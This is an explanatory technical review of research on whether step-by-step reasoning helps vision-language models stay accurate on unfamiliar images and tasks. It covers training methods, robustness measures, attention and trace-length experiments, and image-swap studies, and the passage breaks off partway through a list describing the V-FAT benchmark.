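# Does step-by-step reasoning make vision-language models more robust to unfamiliar images and tasks?

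## What is compared and how robustness is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can read a chart, answer a question about a photograph or solve a geometry problem from its diagram. Many recent VLMs can either answer directly or first write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), which is intermediate text that leads to the answer. The trace often raises accuracy on hard mathematics problems.

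A robust model keeps giving correct answers when the images or tasks differ from its training data, for instance when fog covers a street scene or when a maze is larger than any in the training set. Reasoning could raise accuracy on familiar images and tasks but leave it unchanged, or even lower it, on unfamiliar ones. Studies of this question are hard to compare because they differ in what they count as reasoning and how they measure robustness.

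### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models (Qwen, 2025), a vision encoder turns small patches of the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A small network called the merger then combines each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one vector of the length that the language model uses for its tokens (words or pieces of words). The third part is the language model, which processes image vectors much like text. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the patch vectors go into the context like the embedding of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

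The number of these visual tokens limits how much detail reaches the language model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), each visual token in the Gemma 4 models covers a square of 48 by 48 pixels, and an image can use at most 1,120 tokens. (The 12-billion-parameter version has no separate encoder and projects the raw pixels of each square into the language model.) Lowering the limit from 1,120 tokens to 280 reduces the largest Gemma 4 model's score on InfographicVQA, a test of reading infographics, from 92.0% to 82.8%, and the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 88.4% to 58.7%. Both models wrote reasoning traces in both conditions, so the traces did not make up for the missing detail.

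The language model then generates text one token at a time. For an image I, a question q and an output y, the probability of the output is a product over its tokens:

P(y | I, q) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | I, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In direct answering, y is little more than the answer a. With a reasoning trace z, the model first samples z and then samples the answer given the image, the question and z. Its overall chance of giving answer a is an average over the traces it might have written:

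P(a | I, q) = Σ_z P(z | I, q) · P(a | I, q, z)

The image encoder normally runs once, before the model writes the first word of the trace. The trace therefore adds no new information about the picture unless the model calls a tool that returns another image. It does add computation, as well as text that the answer depends on and that may be wrong.

### How models learn to write traces

Developers first pretrain a VLM on very large collections of text and images and then post-train it, which shapes how it responds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model imitates given answers or given reasoning traces: each step raises the probability of the next token in the example. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning the model produces its own outputs and receives a reward for correct ones. For reasoning models a rule-based program usually checks the final answer, and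 the usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, explain. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, gives response i a reward rᵢ, and in its standard form computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

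Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how much one update can change the model. Suppose two of five responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Qwen, which uses a different RL algorithm, also drops questions that its model always fails or nearly always solves. This kind of reward depends only on the answer, so a response that misdescribes the image but happens to pick the right option gets the same reward as one that reaches it by careful reasoning.

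### Four interventions that go by the name of reasoning

Researchers turn reasoning on and off in four ways, and each leaves other explanations open for a difference in accuracy.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same | Other possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | The instruction | The weights | Hints in the instruction; steps in the "direct" answers too |
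| Switch in one checkpoint | A control marker or a setting | The weights | Reasoning that continues with the switch off; token limits; sampling settings |
| Paired checkpoints | The weights | Architecture and pretraining | Different post-training data |
| Training with or without traces | The training examples | The starting model | Source, length and difficulty of the examples |

(A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights.)

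A step-by-step prompt is the easiest intervention to apply, but it can easily include more than a request for steps. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether VLMs answer in the measurement units of the user's country when the conversation only hints at the country. The models' ordinary reasoning mode helped, and instructions to work out the user's background before answering helped more. However, those instructions also identified the intermediate question that mattered. The non-reasoning side of a comparison needs the same care. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning and non-reasoning models on images with distracting content, using the same open-ended prompt and asking neither for a short answer. This treats both fairly but leaves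 the non-reasoning models free to write out steps as well.

Switching thinking mode on and off in a single model looks like a cleaner comparison, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. In Gemma 4, a marker in the system turn (the part of the prompt that holds general instructions) turns thinking mode on. Experimenters have to set the mode explicitly, since Qwen3.5 opens a thinking block by default and Gemma 4 does not, as *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) notes.

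Turning thinking mode off often does not fully stop a model from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate language model to classify the non-thinking outputs of three text-only Qwen3 models. The classifier found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them, in the visible answer rather than in the thinking block. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,100 tokens per answer and scored 24% in non-thinking mode, compared with 11,400 tokens and 63% in thinking mode. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, wrote 1,700 tokens and scored 7%. Some of the reasoning in non-thinking mode may come from the prompt, because the paper's example question tells the model to reason step by step.

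Small VLMs behave similarly. In *You Only Think Once* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the "direct" answers of three Qwen3.5 models average between 2,000 and 7,000 tokens, compared with 9,100 to 17,300 in thinking mode. A small difference in results between the modes can therefore mean either that reasoning has little effect or that the models reason in both modes. Experimenters have even less control over reasoning in closed models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) could compare only minimal and low thinking for one Gemini model, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not support the minimal setting.

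Token limits can reverse a result. Tan and colleagues grade a response as wrong if it loops or runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Under this rule, Qwen3.5-2B scores 40.1% in thinking mode and 44.2% in direct mode on MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures. When they instead cut the trace off at a fixed budget and forced an answer, thinking-mode accuracy was 46.3%, above the direct-mode score. Limits also vary widely between studies. Miao and colleagues used 2,048 tokens, which they found was enough for their task, while *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* used 8,192 and *CounterCount* (2026) used 16,384. *CounterCount* also samples its thinking-mode answers at random and runs each model once, so some of its differences between models may be noise.

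Comparing paired checkpoints avoids relying on a switch that may not fully turn reasoning off, but the checkpoints also differ in their training data. Qwen3-VL comes in Instruct and Thinking versions, which have separate weights but share their architecture and pretraining. In post-training, the Instruct version learns from ordinary answers and the Thinking version from long reasoning traces. The traces also cover a different selection of problems. Qwen favoured questions that baseline models often failed, gave extra weight to science, mathematics and agent tasks, and removed mathematics problems that a language model could solve without the picture. The Instruct version has also been trained on some reasoning, because the shared pretraining data include more than 12 million image problems with long worked solutions. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, the Thinking version scores 74.6% on MathVision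 and the Instruct version 66.5%, while on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, Instruct leads by 920 points to 875. This comparison alone cannot show whether the traces or other differences in the training data produced either gap.

A model family's name alone does not show which kind of model a study used. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) lists InternVL3.5 among the families with separate thinking and non-thinking checkpoints, whereas Tan and colleagues use it as a single set of weights with two modes.

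Finally, researchers can train the models themselves from the same starting point, with and without reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues did this with a text-only Qwen2.5 model, using 80,000 examples per version. On MATH500, another mathematics test, the version trained only on traces scored 86.7%, and the version trained only on direct answers scored 53.1%. A third version, trained on a mixture, scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with thinking off. The measured benefit of reasoning is therefore about 34 points when the baseline is the direct-answer version, but about 9 points when it is the mixed version with thinking off. The training data also differed in more than the presence of traces, because the traces came from the model DeepSeek-R1 and the direct answers came from an existing dataset.

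RL makes the distinction between thinking and non-thinking models even less clear, because a model trained with RL in non-thinking mode may in practice still think. Zhu and colleagues trained text-only Qwen3 models this way, using GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its internal activations moved toward those of thinking mode. When the researchers reset a small component of the activations that separates the two modes to its value from before RL, 75% of the gain disappeared.

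### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) test data resemble the data a model learned from, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data do not. Write x for the input, which for a VLM includes both image and question, and y for the correct answer. Training data follow a distribution P_tr(x, y) and test data a distribution P_te(x, y). The test is OOD when the two differ. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, a benchmark of unfamiliar objects, give the standard formulas for two ways in which this can happen:

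- Covariate shift: P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x), but P_tr(y | x) = P_te(y | x). The inputs look different, and the correct answer for a given input follows the same rule. Fog on a street photograph is an example.
- Semantic shift: Y_tr ∩ Y_te = ∅, where Y_tr and Y_te are the sets of labels in training and testing. The test consists of new categories, such as animal species that never appeared in training.

These formulas come from image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and they fit VLMs awkwardly. A maze larger than any in training is a covariate shift, because the rule for a legal path has not changed. A game with new rules is formally a covariate shift too if the prompt states the rules, because they are then part of x, even though the new game seems to change P(y | x). Semantic shift is hard to apply because a VLM's labels are open-ended text, so nobody can list Y_tr or show that it shares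 nothing with Y_te. Lin and colleagues therefore widen the term to cover familiar kinds of objects that are marginal to the scene or appear in an odd form. Their paper calls the benchmark's shift semantic in its definition but covariate in its survey of earlier work.

A more basic difficulty is that outsiders rarely know P_tr. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's pretraining data as web documents, code, images and audio up to January 2025, and says it filtered out benchmark material. Such a filter can remove the test questions themselves but may leave similar ones. Qwen, which pretrained on roughly 2.2 trillion tokens, gives far more detail about the types and amounts of data but does not provide the data itself. Training sometimes also targets the shift deliberately. Qwen's RL stage, for example, includes counting tasks with counter-intuitive numbers of objects, meant to correct false expectations.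 A picture of a five-legged dog may therefore look unfamiliar to a person but be close to what such a model was trained on.

Researchers define out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in several ways. Some alter known images with blur, noise or extra objects. The altered images differ from the clean ones, but the model may have seen similar images in training. Others fine-tune a model on data they control and hold back larger sizes or different rules for testing. "OOD" then means unlike the fine-tuning data, though pretraining may still have covered such cases. Lin and colleagues, in recent work on OOD detection, describe a further approach that treats inputs the model gets wrong as OOD. This is practical for catching failures but circular as a test of robustness, because it cannot distinguish unfamiliar questions from difficult ones.

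### Four measures of robustness

Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The simplest measure is accuracy under shift, acc₂ itself. The accuracy drop is acc₁ − acc₂. Relative robustness is the share of the original accuracy that survives, acc₂ / acc₁. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes it as 1 − (acc₁ − acc₂)/acc₁, which is the same number. The following figures are invented, to show how the measures can disagree:

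| Invented example | Direct answering | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary data | 80% | 88% |
| Accuracy under shift | 68% | 72% |
| Accuracy drop | 12 points | 16 points |
| Relative robustness | 85.0% | 81.8% |

Thinking gets four more questions in a hundred right under shift, so it is the better mode for shifted data. But it also has the larger drop in accuracy and the lower relative robustness. Its advantage shrinks from 8 points to 4, so reasoning did not protect the model against the shift. One study could correctly report these results as "reasoning improves OOD accuracy" and another as "reasoning models are less robust".

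Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran into the same problem with ordinary image classifiers. Across a testbed of 204 models, those with higher accuracy on the standard test set mostly had higher accuracy under shift too, along a very regular line. A better score under shift might then reflect nothing more than a better model. Their remedy is effective robustness:

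ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here β(acc₁) is the accuracy under shift expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line, on transformed axes, through models with no special robustness training. A positive ρ means that a model does better under shift than expected from its standard accuracy. In the invented example, the effective robustness of thinking depends on how ordinary models with 88% standard accuracy perform under shift. It is +2 points if they typically score 70% and −2 points if they typically score 74%.

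Effective robustness is probably the best of the four measures for this question, but it is hard to apply. A baseline requires many comparable models, and two modes of one model give only two points. VLMs also have very different training data, which matters because *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that, for models that match images with captions, the source of the training data affects effective robustness but the amount alone does not. *VLM Robustness*, an unfinished blog post, reports that more than 60 VLMs fall near a common line on image classification, even when the prompt is reworded. This is encouraging, but the post is a draft and covers naming objects rather than multi-step reasoning.

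Relative robustness, the ratio of shifted accuracy to original accuracy, is easier to compute but can mislead. Taori and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with an intervention and the same model without it. In the invented example, thinking is 4 points better on their measure, but direct answering has the higher ratio. The ratio also doesn't account for guessing. On questions with four options, a model that falls from 50% to 25% is doing no better than chance, but its ratio is still 50%.

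Relative robustness also depends on how results are averaged. For one VLM on two mathematics benchmarks, Sun and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 46.6% on clean images and 40.2% on corrupted ones. The ratio of those means is 86.3%, but they report a relative robustness of 89.9%, presumably because they averaged many separate ratios. They also measure retention, the share of questions answered correctly on clean images that are still answered correctly after the change. Retention can be lower than relative robustness, which also counts wrong answers that become right by luck. In the invented example, direct answering might keep 64 of its 80 correct answers and gain 4 new ones, so its retention would be 80% and its relative robustness 85%.

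## How written reasoning can help or harm an answer about an image

The model's answer depends on both the image and its written reasoning, so the reasoning can improve the answer when it is correct and worsen it when it is wrong or incomplete. Whether reasoning makes a model more robust depends on which effect grows as images or tasks become less familiar.

### How a trace can help

Writing out steps can turn an unfamiliar task into several familiar ones. A model may never have seen a question about the combined profit of a country's top three industries, but its training almost certainly included reading values off charts, ranking numbers and adding them. The written steps also store intermediate results, so the model does not have to work out every value and the total at once when it starts its answer. It can also correct a mistake in the steps before it gives its answer.

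Reasoning models score higher on ordinary problems in mathematics and expert knowledge. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 40.1% on six mathematical benchmarks, while Vision-R1, a model of the same size trained to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, averages 49.1%. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 800 questions from four benchmarks of mathematics and expert knowledge. The Thinking version of the largest Qwen3-VL model scores 88.8%, and the Instruct version scores 81.1%. The gap is much wider for the smaller Kimi-VL, at 69.8% to 48.4%.

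The gains are less consistent on questions that mainly require looking carefully. On HallusionBench, a test of misleading and easily misread images, Tian and colleagues report scores of 49.5% for Vision-R1 and 50.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

These models also differ in their training, so the traces may not explain the whole difference. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the trace more directly by leaving it empty while keeping the same reasoning model and trace format. Accuracy fell on both mathematics and perception benchmarks, which suggests that the content of the trace matters. However, the models had learned to write a trace every time, so an empty one was itself unfamiliar to them.

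### How a trace can harm

An early misreading can spread because later steps build on it. Tian's slides for *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* include a photograph of four white cats. The model listed the cats one by one, described a fifth that does not exist, and answered 5. When the researchers cut the trace off after the second cat and asked for an answer, it answered 4. In another example, about industry profits, the model gave the correct total of 20.5 after writing out the figures for only one industry, but 22.7 after the full trace. Neither shortened trace contained enough information for the answer, so the model presumably took the rest from the image, though it may have guessed. With no trace, the model answered both questions incorrectly. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how a short trace can help even when continuing it leads to a wrong answer.

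Attention may also shift from the image to the text. At each step, the language model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights in each attention unit add up to one. As the reasoning trace grows, its words can therefore take weight away from the image. If this reduces visual grounding (how much an answer or reasoning step depends on what is in the image), the model has to rely more on other information.

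One such source is its language prior, the answer that text statistics alone make likely. Dogs usually have four legs, so a model that hardly uses the picture will usually be right about a dog's legs but wrong about the five-legged dog. Language priors are therefore most likely to mislead a model on unusual images, which are the ones a robustness test is most likely to include.

### A two-factor illustration

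A simple model shows how these effects could combine. Suppose a question requires one visual fact. Let r be the chance that the model reads this fact correctly and s the chance that it then infers the right answer. Accuracy is

A = r × s

In an example with invented values, reasoning improves a model's inference from 0.70 to 0.85 but makes it slightly worse at reading clean images and much worse at reading shifted ones.

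| Invented example | Reading, r | Inference, s | Accuracy, r × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, direct answering | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| Clean images, thinking | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.782 |
| Shifted images, direct answering | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.420 |
| Shifted images, thinking | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.408 |

Thinking scores almost 12 points higher than direct answering on clean images and about 1 point lower on shifted ones. It scores higher as long as its chance of reading the fact is more than 0.70/0.85, or about 82%, of the chance in direct answering. Its chance is 97% of that in direct answering on the clean images and 80% on the shifted ones. Relative robustness is 63% for direct answering and 52% for thinking.

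A different shift could give the opposite result. Suppose the pictures stay clear but the rules of the task change, so that inference falls to 0.40 in direct answering and to 0.70 in thinking. Accuracy is then 0.38 for direct answering and 0.644 for thinking, so the advantage of reasoning more than doubles. Whether reasoning improves robustness may therefore depend on the kind of shift.

The illustration makes strong assumptions. It treats reading and inference as separate stages, although a model can return to the image halfway through its reasoning. It also assumes that blurry or unusual images do not affect inference and that a model never gets the right answer after misreading the fact. If a model still had a one-in-four chance of picking the right option after a misreading, accuracy on the shifted images would be 0.52 for direct answering and 0.538 for thinking, so thinking would again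 be ahead. Many questions also need several facts. With seven facts, each read independently with the chances in the table, direct answering would be slightly better even on clean images.

None of this says whether real models lose reading accuracy when they reason. That has to come from experiments.

### Weaker and less focused attention

Liu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, using five benchmarks of visual hallucination (claims about things that are not in the picture). The reasoning models hallucinated more at both sizes tested, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Performance declined less in models trained only with RL than in those that had SFT first. Liu and colleagues also found that a reasoning model gave less attention to visual tokens than its non-reasoning counterpart, especially in deeper layers, and more to instruction tokens.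 They interpret this as a greater reliance on language priors, but the instruction includes the question, so attention to it is not necessarily a bad sign.

Tian and colleagues tracked how much of Vision-R1's attention went to the image as the model reasoned through one randomly chosen geometry problem. The share fell to a negligible level by the end. They call this decline visual forgetting.

Part of such a decline occurs because the trace adds text tokens. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 visual tokens and 100 text tokens, the image gets 91% of it. After a trace of another 1,000 tokens, the image gets 48%, even though attention is still spread evenly. The trace may also contain information about the image, which the model can use without attending to the visual tokens again. A falling share of attention to the image is therefore weak evidence that the answer is less grounded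 in it.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, used a measure that avoids the first problem. They compare attention within the image:

Γ = (mean attention per visual token in the relevant region) / (mean attention per visual token in the whole image)

A Γ of 3 means that the part of the image needed for the answer gets three times the average attention, and a Γ below 1 means that it gets less than average. They tested seven models on 1,450 questions about text in photographs, taken from the TextVQA dataset, for which they had boxes around the relevant regions. Each model answered with a direct prompt, a prompt to reason step by step, and a prompt that guided it to the relevant region. Γ was lowest with the reasoning prompt and highest with the region prompt, and it was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Direct answering was also more accurate than reasoning.

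Most of the failed traces described the picture correctly, but often described irrelevant parts of it. In the two-factor model, r is the chance of reading the fact that the question needs, so a trace with many true observations can still have a low r.

This experiment is limited as evidence about drift, however, because Peng and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the question, before the first word of the trace. Their result shows that a request for reasoning already scatters attention, not that attention fades as the trace gets longer.

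Changing a model's attention gives stronger evidence than measuring it. Peng and colleagues first identified the attention heads (the parallel attention units in each layer) that focus most sharply on the image. Blocking these heads from attending to the visual tokens cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 86.9% to 40.5%, while blocking the same number of random heads made no difference. This confirms that the model needs these heads to read the image, but not that reasoning impairs them. Peng and colleagues then increased the heads' attention to the relevant region while the model wrote its response. Accuracy rose in 10 of 12 comparisons across four models and three benchmarks, by two points or less in nine of them and by 7.3 points in the tenth. Scattered attention therefore seems to cause some errors, though it is probably not the main cause on most of these benchmarks.

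### Trace length and perception errors

In *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?* (2025), Bae, Ok and colleagues gave four reasoning models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the simple task of identifying which of nine classes (such as bird, dog or vehicle) the main object in a picture belonged to. All four models were less accurate when their reasoning traces were longer. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling, because more computation usually improves results.

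Hard pictures can produce both long traces and wrong answers, so lower accuracy on longer traces doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens on easy pictures and gets 95% right, and writes 400 tokens on hard ones and gets 60% right. Accuracy falls with length, but if the model had stopped after 100 tokens on the hard pictures, it might have got only 50% of them right. Bae and colleagues say that their result is not causal. They let the models choose the length because prompts to control it did not work. They also found that adding distracting objects lowered accuracy without making traces much longer, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

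Tian and colleagues tested what the later part of a trace does by varying its length while keeping the question fixed. In their method, called early decision, they stopped the trace at a comma, full stop or line break, told the model that time was up, and had it answer at once. They did this at different points in the trace for three reasoning models on four benchmarks. Accuracy first rose as the models reasoned for longer, then levelled off or declined. On HallusionBench and MMStar, which depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2 points below its peak. On these two benchmarks, the later steps therefore did some harm on average, cancelling almost all the benefit of reasoning.

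Tian and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's wrong answers by the main error in the trace. It classed 55% as perception errors, such as a misread chart, and 33% as logical errors. Answering earlier could have avoided more than half of the perception errors, or about 32% of all errors. The 32% figure is probably too high, because Tian and colleagues counted an error as avoidable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. They note that this measure is loose. With several attempts, a model will sometimes be right by luck. For example, four independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time. Real early answers are not independent or random, but nobody could know in advance which of them to trust.

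Showing the model the image again may reduce the harm from later reasoning steps. Tian and colleagues inserted a smaller copy of the image at four points in the trace, and accuracy ended about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning. Inserting sentences such as "I need to see the image" helped less. This supports the idea of visual forgetting, but the copies arrived as new user messages, so the interruption itself may also have helped. Lookback decoding, which returns a model to the image while it writes, builds on a similar idea.

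Liu and colleagues instead controlled length by adjusting the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations over a group of long traces and a group of short ones, and took the difference as a direction for "longer reasoning". Adding a small multiple of this direction makes the model write more, and subtracting it makes the model write less. Accuracy again rose and then fell as traces got longer, and it peaked at longer traces for mathematics questions than for perception questions. Long traces tend to come from hard questions, so the direction may represent difficulty as well as length. The tests also covered only short traces, up to about 600 tokens for mathematics and 300 for perception, whereas newer models often write thousands.

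From such curves Liu and colleagues calculate RH-AUC, a measure of how well a model balances reasoning against hallucination. They test the model at several trace lengths on RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. At each length they record its reasoning accuracy R and its perception accuracy H, and rescale both to run from 0 to 1. After sorting the results by R, they compute the area under the curve:

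RH-AUC = Σᵢ ½ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)(Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ)

Suppose three lengths give the rescaled pairs (0, 1), (0.5, 0.8) and (1, 0), with R first. The area is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. This is a good result because, at the middle length, the model keeps most of its perception while gaining half of the possible improvement in reasoning. If perception fell in a straight line as reasoning improved, the area would be 0.5. The nine models that Liu and colleagues tested score between 0.46 and 0.63.

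RH-AUC is useful for comparing the shapes of trade-offs but can be misleading as an overall score. A model whose perception and reasoning improve together in a straight line also gets 0.5, although it has no trade-off. And the rescaling hides much of the difference in accuracy between models. Ocean-R1-3B scores 0.53 and ThinkLite-VL-7B scores 0.52, even though ThinkLite-VL-7B is more accurate by 10.5 points on the perception questions and 4.8 points on the reasoning questions.

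### When earlier text overrides the image

Shi and colleagues tested what happens when the trace and the image disagree. They made 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. A model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then swapped in the other image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the trace, and let the model continue. A model that really checks the image should give the answer that fits the new image.

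Most did not. The largest Qwen3-VL Thinking model's accuracy fell from 88.8% when it was given the new image from the start to 34.1% after a swap. Its Instruct version fell much less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. Thinking versions lost more than Instruct versions in every family tested. Accuracy was no better when Shi and colleagues swapped the image at points where the models had written that they would check something.

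Several interventions suggest that the models could still read the new image. When a user message told the large Thinking model to examine the image again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%, with the whole old trace still in the context. Doubling the attention to visual tokens raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 36.6% to 54.8% and its Instruct version from 46.6% to 54.5%, which nearly closed the gap between them. Accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers kept less of the old trace, but this result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content, because a shorter piece of the trace also contains fewer statements about the wrong image.

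Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, used the same image pairs to find out what the models take from the old trace. They tested 16 models, each only on pairs where it could answer correctly for both images separately. Their two main measures are:

- Visual update rate (VUR): the percentage of responses that match the correct answer for the current image.
- Prior-answer rate (PAR): the percentage of responses that match the answer for the earlier image.

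In one test, the old trace appeared as a finished reply, and the user then asked the same question about the current image. Averaged over three pairs of models, VUR was 35.6% for the Thinking versions and 53.9% for the Instruct versions. The gaps were 22 and 28 points for two sizes of Qwen3-VL, but 4 points for Kimi-VL.

A low VUR does not always mean that the model repeated its old answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, VUR was 22.6% and PAR only 7.0%, so about 70% of its responses matched neither image. Clearer evidence comes from a second test, in which the model continued the old trace without a new user message, as in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. Here PAR was 56.2% for the Thinking version of the 8-billion-parameter model and 27.6% for the Instruct version. For the 32-billion-parameter model it was 47.2% and 19.6%. So the Thinking versions repeated the old answer about twice as often.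 (A limit of 256 tokens may have cut off some of the other responses, and each version had its own set of eligible questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.)

To separate the effect of the old trace's content from that of its length, Fan and colleagues deleted the sentences that contained evidence for the old answer. Across the 16 models, PAR was 14.6% after this deletion, compared with 77.1% when they deleted a similar amount of other text. Deleting only the stated final answer made little difference on average. The models therefore seem to reuse the observations and calculations in the trace, not just its conclusion. But Fan and colleagues counted any sentence with a number or a word like "angle" or "therefore" as evidence, so the experiment cannot show which kind of statement matters most.

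PAR was also higher for longer old traces, at 46% for the longest quarter and 31% for the shortest. Fan and colleagues treat this only as a correlation, for the same reason that applies to inverse scaling.

Nobody swaps the image during ordinary use, so Fan and colleagues also collected mistakes that four Qwen3-VL models had made on the original benchmarks. They asked each model to check the image again, either with its faulty trace in the context or without it. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking corrected 25.6% of its mistakes with the trace and 52.0% without it. The Instruct version corrected 42.3% with the trace and 61.4% without it. This is probably the best evidence here that an error in a trace makes a later correct answer less likely, because the model, question and image stay the same. Some of the errors may have begun with a mistake in arithmetic or logic rather than a misreading of the image.

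## Thinking and non-thinking modes across model sizes

In the image-swap experiments, Fan and colleagues found a similar gap between the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters. This gives little sign that a larger model avoids the harm that reasoning does to a smaller one. But they gave the models a misleading trace. In ordinary use a model writes its own, and a larger model might avoid the harm by misreading fewer images or making fewer mistakes in its trace.

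Testing this requires thinking and direct answering in at least two sizes of the same model, on both ordinary and shifted images. For a model of size N and a set of images c, the benefit of thinking is

B(N, c) = acc_thinking(N, c) − acc_direct(N, c)

and the effect of the shift on that benefit is

ΔB(N) = B(N, shifted) − B(N, ordinary)

A positive ΔB means that a model loses fewer points with thinking than with direct answering when the images change, and a negative ΔB means that it loses more. If ΔB is positive for small models and negative for large ones, or the reverse, then whether thinking makes a model more robust depends on its size. Few studies publish all the scores needed to calculate ΔB.

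### Stylised faces and words

*The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete set of scores. The researchers altered pictures of celebrity faces and printed words in two ways. They changed the pixels slightly with corruptions such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, and they used an image generator to redraw each picture in a new style, such as origami or pixel art, while keeping its layout, so that a face could blend into a landscape. They treat the corrupted images as in-distribution and the stylised ones as out-of-distribution.

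Two of their tasks have four options. In image matching, the model sees a picture and picks its altered version. In the grid game, it sees an altered picture and finds the original in a two-by-two grid. The wrong options include similar faces and words that differ by one letter.

Anvekar and colleagues ran these tasks on InternVL3.5 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in thinking and non-thinking variants. Averaged over both tasks and both kinds of picture, the 8-billion-parameter model did far worse when thinking than when answering directly. It scored 11.9% rather than 40.1% on unaltered images, and 16.4% rather than 29.2% on stylised images.

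With the 14-billion-parameter model, direct answering scored higher on unaltered images (57.9% to 47.0%), but thinking scored higher on stylised ones (39.1% to 36.0%), giving a ΔB of about +14 points. Anvekar and colleagues say the larger thinking variant follows the same poor trend as the smaller one, but it scored higher than direct answering in all four comparisons on stylised images, by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Corruptions did little harm to either variant.

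The 8-billion-parameter result probably reflects failed answers more than poor vision. The thinking variant scored 4.0% on image matching with unaltered faces, where random guessing would score 25%, so many responses probably contained no usable answer. The prompt required JSON, a structured text format, and a long trace gives a model more opportunity to break the format or stop before the answer. The prompt also called for written reasoning in every response, so the non-thinking variants reasoned too. The scores on unaltered images appear to come from only about 100 faces and 100 words, so small differences are unreliable.

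Thinking seems to cause a much larger loss on a third task. The model receives a picture with boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and must draw the same boxes on an altered version. The score measures how well its boxes overlap with the correct ones. For faces, the 14-billion-parameter thinking variant's score fell from 85.0% on unaltered pictures to 11.2% on stylised ones, while the non-thinking variant's score rose from 49.4% to 52.3%.

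But this task may reward the wrong behaviour. Since stylising keeps the layout, a model could score almost full marks by copying the boxes it was given. The prompt also included an instruction to return an empty list if the model could not confidently find a feature. A model that found no clear face in the stylised picture and followed this instruction would score zero. The drop to 11.2% may reflect such caution as well as worse perception.

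Trace length had different effects on familiar and unfamiliar faces. On unaltered faces, most traces that repaired an error were short, and some traces of around 2,000 tokens still failed. On stylised faces, repairs were rare and came mainly from longer traces, while most failed traces ended early. Stopping early would have avoided some errors in Tian and colleagues' tests, but it might prevent some repairs on unfamiliar images. The evidence is thin because there were few repairs and the models determined the trace length.

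### Images and questions that invite the wrong answer

A model may also see an image clearly and still give the answer it expects. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, tested this with 4,026 questions built from about 800 sets of images. The questions have three levels:

- Level 1 pairs an unusual image, such as an object in an odd colour, with a neutral question.
- Level 2 pairs an ordinary image with a question that states something false about it.
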